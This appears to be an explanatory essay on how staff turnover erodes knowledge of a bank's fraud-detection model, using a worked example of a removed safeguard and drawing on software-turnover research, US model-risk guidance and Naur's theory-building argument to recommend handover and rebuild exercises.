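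An alarm is useful only if someone acts on it. Suppose the alarm for missed fraud still goes to the inbox of an engineer who has left. If gangs change tactics and 40 more frauds a day get through, the bank loses €33,600 for each week that nobody reads the message.

The engineer may also have been the only person who knew which other programs use the model. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015) calls programs that use a model without its maintainers' knowledge undeclared consumers. Suppose the banking app is one, and it asks customers to confirm any payment with a fraud score above 2 per cent. When fraud doubles, the engineer's successor recalibrates the model by doubling the odds in every score. Payments that used to score just over 1 per cent now need confirmation, and the bank discovers the link when customers complain.

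People can also lose this knowledge without leaving the company. Robillard (2021), in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, interviewed 27 developers and managers at three companies and collected 41 situations in which knowledge was lost because a colleague was absent. Some colleagues had only moved to another team, but no longer remembered what they had built. At one company, a client cut a project from four full-time developers to eight hours of work a month, and the developers then forgot details they had never written down.

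### A successor removes the random release

Suppose the bank never recorded why it releases 1 per cent of flagged payments at random, and the engineer who introduced the practice leaves in September 2026. The successor reviews a month of losses and finds 48 frauds, worth €5,760, that the model scored above the threshold but the software approved. The cause is a line of code that skips the block at random. It looks left over from a test, so the successor removes it on 1 October.

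The share of frauds stopped rises at once from 79.2 to 80 per cent, which saves the bank €192 a day. The model was already identifying 160 frauds a day, but the bank was releasing 1.6 of them.

The harm comes much later. Assume that each quarterly version learns from a year of payments, excluding the latest 45 days, so the old releases remain in the training data for more than a year. For late-night orders to new addresses, a day with releases adds, after weighting, an average of 100 payments and 20 frauds to the training data. A day without them adds only the ten payments that the model approves, with an average of 0.2 frauds. If a share f of the days have no releases, the fraud rate in the training data for this pattern is

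(20(1 − f) + 0.2f) / (100(1 − f) + 10f)

| Version trained on | Days without releases, out of 365 | Fraud rate in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | 47 | 19.7% |
| 1 April 2027 | 137 | 19.0% |
| 1 July 2027 | 228 | 17.4% |
| 1 October 2027 | 320 | 12.5% |
| 1 January 2028 | 365 | 2.0% |

The first four versions keep blocking the pattern, because the rate is well above the bank's 5 per cent threshold. The fifth could easily approve it, which would let through almost 20 more frauds a day. By then the removal has saved about €88,000, but the new losses exceed that within 37 days, before the first chargebacks arrive. Anyone who investigates will probably suspect a new gang before they suspect a small correction made 15 months earlier.

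The reference test set might reveal the fault before deployment, because it contains late-night frauds from the old random sample. But a successor who considers the releases a bug may delete those cases too.

The successor's decision was reasonable given what they could see, so the bank should put the explanation where the next engineer will find it. The bank normally releases about 350 payments a month, so the program that prepares the training data could stop if it finds no releases and display a message explaining what they are for.

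### What studies of software turnover measured

No published study appears to have measured how staff turnover affects the robustness of a machine learning system in use. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers can see who wrote each line of code and when that person stopped contributing.

Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, adapted a method that financial firms use to estimate rare, large losses. They studied Google's Chrome browser and a project at the telecommunications company Avaya, and counted a file as abandoned when people who had left were responsible for at least 90 per cent of it. On average, 209 of the Avaya project's files became abandoned each quarter. For the worst 5 per cent of quarters, the estimated average was 797, or 3.8 times as many.

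The Avaya estimate came from only eight quarters, so its worst cases depend heavily on the curve the researchers fitted to the data. But Nassif and Robillard, in *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, found the same general pattern in eight open-source projects, where the worst quarters averaged between 1.9 and 11.4 times the usual loss. In seven of the eight, at least 25% of the abandoned files remained for two years or more without anyone deleting them or taking them over. A bank that prepares only for one departure at a time will therefore be unprepared for the quarters with the largest losses.

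File counts are a rough measure of knowledge. Nassif and Robillard point out that a reviewer may understand a file without having edited it. An engineer may also have edited a file without understanding all of it, and this error matters more for the random release. If several current engineers had edited the surrounding code, the file would not count as abandoned, even if none of them knew why the release existed.

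Studies have reached different conclusions about how staff turnover affects software defects. Never Work in Theory's *Organizational Volatility and Its Effects on Software* (2011) summarises research by Audris Mockus, who found that customers were more likely to report defects after people had recently left an organisation. New arrivals had no such effect, perhaps because they began with simple tasks. Donadelli, Zhu and Rigby repeated the analysis on Chrome in *Organizational Volatility and Post-release Defects* (2015). After allowing for the number of people who shared the code, they unexpectedly found fewer defects where more developers had left or joined.

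*Myth* (2024) rejects in its full title the idea that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities, but it cites a study of 174 projects in which those with higher turnover tended to fix bugs more slowly. This does not show that turnover caused the delays, since developers may also leave projects that are already in trouble.

#### The truck factor

The truck factor, or bus factor, is the smallest number of people whose sudden loss would stall a project. If only one engineer understands the random release, its truck factor is one. *Will You Come Back to Contribute?* (2021) cites a finding that most open-source projects do not survive when their key developers leave and nobody replaces them.

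When an open-source project loses its key developers, its users may take over. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) reports that 53 per cent of new key developers were motivated by their own use of the project and the need to save it. Nobody outside the bank uses its fraud model, so the bank has to arrange replacement developers itself.

Simple estimates of the truck factor can also exaggerate the danger. Rigby and colleagues found that actual losses were smaller than in simulations where developers left at random, possibly because the most involved developers are less likely to leave. In *Bus Factor In Practice*, Jabrayilzade (2022) added data on code reviews and meetings to such estimates, because people learn there about code they did not write. On 13 projects at the software company JetBrains, the resulting estimates predicted the truck factor and the key developers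 only slightly better than an existing tool. The bank's system is small enough that a manager can simply ask who can explain each safeguard.

### Evidence closer to machine learning

Even research on machine learning projects provides little evidence about robustness. *Understanding Open Source Contributor Profiles in Popular Machine Learning Libraries* (2024) studied 7,640 contributors to six libraries and found that long-term contributors gradually moved away from the most technical and intensive work. A team could therefore keep the same people and still have fewer who knew the technical details, but the study did not test whether this shift made the software or any model less robust.

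The harm from missing data records is better documented. Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, Africa and the United States for *“Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work”* (2021). About a fifth described problems that began with poor documentation between organisations and grew worse at later stages. Without records of how others had collected the data, teams had to guess, and some eventually discarded a dataset or collected it again. These are practitioners' own accounts. The missing knowledge usually belonged to another organisation rather than a former colleague, but a successor who finds an unexplained weight of 100 in the training data faces much the same problem.

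Replication studies test whether outsiders can repeat work from what its authors left behind. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen and colleagues tried to repeat 22 highly cited AI studies and at least partly repeated half of them. They succeeded with 86 per cent of the studies that shared both code and data, but only 33 per cent of those that shared data alone. Studies with better-documented data were more likely to be repeated, but how well the code was documented made no clear difference as long as the code was available.

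These percentages are imprecise because they come from so few studies, and researchers who share their code may also work more carefully in other ways. Repeating a published result is also easier than keeping a live system working when fraud changes. Still, the findings support keeping the exact code for every model and spending most of the documentation time on the data, since a successor can run poorly explained code but can't recover how someone chose the payments.

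### When robustness tools lose their maintainers

The bank also depends on people it doesn't employ. If its engineers test the model with an open-source attack tool, someone has to keep adapting that tool to new software and attacks. Owotogbe and colleagues examined 28 such tools on 21 January 2026 and classified 22 as inactive, meaning nobody had changed the main version of the code in the previous 180 days. Five were active, and the owner of the remaining one had closed it to changes.

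They estimated that half of such tools become inactive within about 3.4 years. A new tool has a 92 per cent chance of still being active after one year and a 30 per cent chance after five. If the bank relied on three new tools and their fates were independent, the chance that all three would still be active after five years would be less than 3 per cent.

An inactive tool may still work. AutoAttack, which RobustBench uses to compare defended image models, last changed in 2023. A fixed test is useful for comparing models from different years, but becomes less informative about current attackers. Popularity does not guarantee maintenance. CleverHans, an older attack library, was among the inactive tools despite having more than 6,400 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The study did not examine why maintainers stopped, but about four in five tools came from universities,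 where work may end with a grant or a publication.

For each tool, Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact version, its maintenance status and the other software it needs. The bank should also keep a working copy, in case the original disappears or stops running on newer machines. When its own engineers retire a tool, they should say so explicitly. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Navigating Dependency Abandonment* describes an analysis of widely used JavaScript packages, which found that projects removed an abandoned package significantly faster if its maintainers had announced that they would no longer maintain it.

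### What US regulators ask of banks

American bank regulators have long treated documentation as protection against losing the people who know a model. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, called for enough detail to allow "parties unfamiliar with a model to understand how the model operates", and its limitations and key assumptions.

The FDIC (2024), another US bank regulator, publishes the full text in the version it adopted in 2017. According to the text, such records are often poor because people who know a model well may not see the value of documenting it, so banks should give them incentives to do so. The text recommends listing who is responsible for developing and validating each model. It also advises banks to keep as much in-house knowledge as possible of any model they buy, in case the supplier ends the contract or goes out of business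 and the bank loses access to all the model's developers at once.

In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the older text. The new guidance's short paragraph on documentation no longer mentions readers unfamiliar with a model, but says that documentation "can help maximize the likelihood of continuity of operations". The guidance still recommends making clear who is responsible for each stage of a model's life.

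SR 26-2 mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. It covers conventional statistical and AI models but excludes generative and agentic AI, so at an American bank of that size it would cover the fraud model but not the language model that summarises customers' emails. The guidance leaves banks to choose suitable controls for systems it does not cover. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the third agency behind the new guidance, announces plans to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

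The newer approach lets a bank spend less effort on models that matter little. For the fraud model, however, the 2011 wording is the better guide, because it is much easier for a bank to check whether someone unfamiliar with the model understands the records than whether the records have made continuity more likely.

### Handing the system over

Pee, Kankanhalli and colleagues, in *Mitigating the Impact of Member Turnover in Information Systems Development Projects*, assume that no organisation can prevent turnover completely. Nassif and Robillard report that this research found succession planning and stored knowledge helped limit the harm. The bank can combine the two in a handover that starts long before anyone resigns.

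#### Name owners and deputies

Every safeguard, alarm and outside dependency should have a named owner and a deputy who can also explain it. Suppose each engineer has a 15 per cent chance of leaving in any year. If only one person understands a safeguard, the chance of losing that person within two years is 28 per cent. With two people, the chance of losing both is about 8 per cent if their departures are independent. The risk is higher if both might follow the same manager to another company or lose their jobs in the same round of cuts.

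Alarms should go to a role, such as the duty engineer, so that they still reach someone when an employee's account closes. The bank should test them by sending a harmless message and checking that someone responds.

Existing staff often make good successors. Wilson (2021), reviewing work by Rigby and colleagues, notes that 81 per cent of the developers who took over abandoned files at Avaya had at least a year's experience there, compared with 54 per cent at Chrome. Rigby and colleagues estimated that having successors could reduce the expected loss of knowledge by up to 15 per cent. This benefit is modest, so the bank needs to do more than name successors.

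#### Let the successor do the work

The departing engineer should overlap with the successor for a few weeks and watch the successor do the work. One of Robillard's interviewees warned that a person can leave a handover session believing they understand everything, then struggle with the first real customer problem. Another asked a departing developer to pick out the relevant code changes and go through them step by step, and the team later used those changes as a model for new work.

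Recordings are a weak substitute for this. Robillard's participants described hour-long videos that were tedious to search and recordings that disappeared when the person who made them left. A short written note beside the relevant code is easier to find, and the bank should keep it somewhere that does not depend on one employee's account.

#### Rebuild the model from the records alone

An engineer who did not build the model should then try to run it without help, on a copy of the system with no connection to live payments:

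1. Rebuild the training data for the current version.
2. Retrain the model and run the reference tests.
3. Restore the previous version and check that it works.
4. Write down every question that the records do not answer.
5. Get the answers from the departing engineer, correct the records, and repeat the failed steps with someone else.

The engineer should check the fraud rate in the training data before training. It should be about 0.2 per cent. If it is near 0.04 per cent, the engineer has probably given released payments a weight of 1 instead of 100.

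A retrained model rarely matches the original exactly, because training usually involves randomness. The departing engineer can measure the normal difference by training twice on the same data. Suppose those two versions disagree on 60 of 100,000 payments. If the rebuilt model disagrees with the original on 70, the records are probably sufficient. If it disagrees on 900, the records lack something important, even if both models catch 80 per cent of frauds.

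The bank's sample record would probably fail at step 3 because it lists the input software for model 14 but not for model 13. Someone who restored model 13 with the newer software might feed it amounts in the wrong unit. Testing on a copy would let the bank find this problem before real payments were waiting.

An experienced engineer is usually the safer person to run the system, but may fill gaps in the records from memory without noticing. A newcomer will ask about everything the records omit. The bank could have a newcomer carry out the exercise and make an experienced engineer the owner.

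The bank should repeat the exercise every year, because some people leave with little or no notice. Robillard found that two weeks' notice could still feel sudden to a team, and that holidays and sick leave caused similar problems on a smaller scale. An engineer's holiday is therefore a useful test. If colleagues have to phone the engineer, the bank has found a gap while the engineer can still fill it.

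### Naur's objection

The computer scientist Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that records cannot fully replace the people who built a program. He used "theory" to mean the programmers' understanding of how the program relates to the world, why each part is as it is, and how to change it sensibly. He thought people acquired it by working on the program with those who already had it, and that nobody could rebuild it from documentation alone. If the whole team had left, he preferred to let a new team solve the original problem from scratch.

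Naur described a group that set out to extend another group's compiler. The new group had the full code, extensive documentation and advice from the first group. It still proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the design and discussed at length in the documentation. The first group spotted the problem immediately and found simpler solutions.

Robillard's interviews support part of this argument. Participants described hints and fine adjustments that colleagues knew but had not written down. One manager struggled to follow his own notes because he had never carried out the steps alone. But others said a good design document could spare them any problem, and some teams rebuilt lost knowledge by running the code and studying old incidents. That took time. One developer worked more than eight hours a day for three or four days just to locate a fault.

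Naur's claim is therefore too strong for routine operation. Someone who has never met the builders can restore model 13 if the instructions are complete, and the successful replications by Gundersen and colleagues also show how much outsiders can do with code and data. The claim is more convincing for changes that nobody foresaw. Suppose the bank wants the model to score instant transfers, whose recipients may withdraw the money within seconds. The record explains the random release for card payments, where the bank can refund the customer and limit its own loss, but it doesn't establish whether the same release rate would be sensible for transfers. An engineer who understood the original choice would know to weigh the value of the labels against the money the bank may never recover.

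The handover exercise should therefore include a change as well as a rebuild. A manager might propose removing the random release to save €70,000 a year and ask the successor to assess the idea. It is more reassuring if the successor can work out when the late-night frauds would return than if they only repeat the record. Rebuilding the model also gives the successor practice, as well as testing the documents. It is close to Naur's own remedy but takes less work than starting again, and the original engineer may still be there to correct mistakes.

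### Stale and AI-written records

An outdated record can be worse than a missing one because a successor may trust it. Suppose the bank raises the release rate to 2 per cent, so the correct weight falls to 50, but the record still gives 100. A successor who follows the record will count each released payment twice over. The flagged payments would then appear to contain 320 frauds a day instead of 160, and the fraud rate in the training data would be

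(40 + 320) / (98,842 + 2,316) ≈ 0.36 per cent

The rebuild would expose this error, because the correct rate is 0.2 per cent. It is less good at exposing errors in the recorded reasons, because reasons don't affect the calculation. If someone wrongly recorded that the random release was for testing the bank's servers, the rebuilt model would still match the original.

The rebuild would also fail to reveal a wrong reason drafted by a language model, so the bank should label such drafts as unconfirmed and ask the departing engineer to check them before leaving. Each approved entry should link to evidence, such as the incident that led to the safeguard or a test comparing models trained with and without the released payments. If the engineer has already left, the successor can repeat that comparison. Until they have the result, they should keep the safeguard and record its purpose as unknown.
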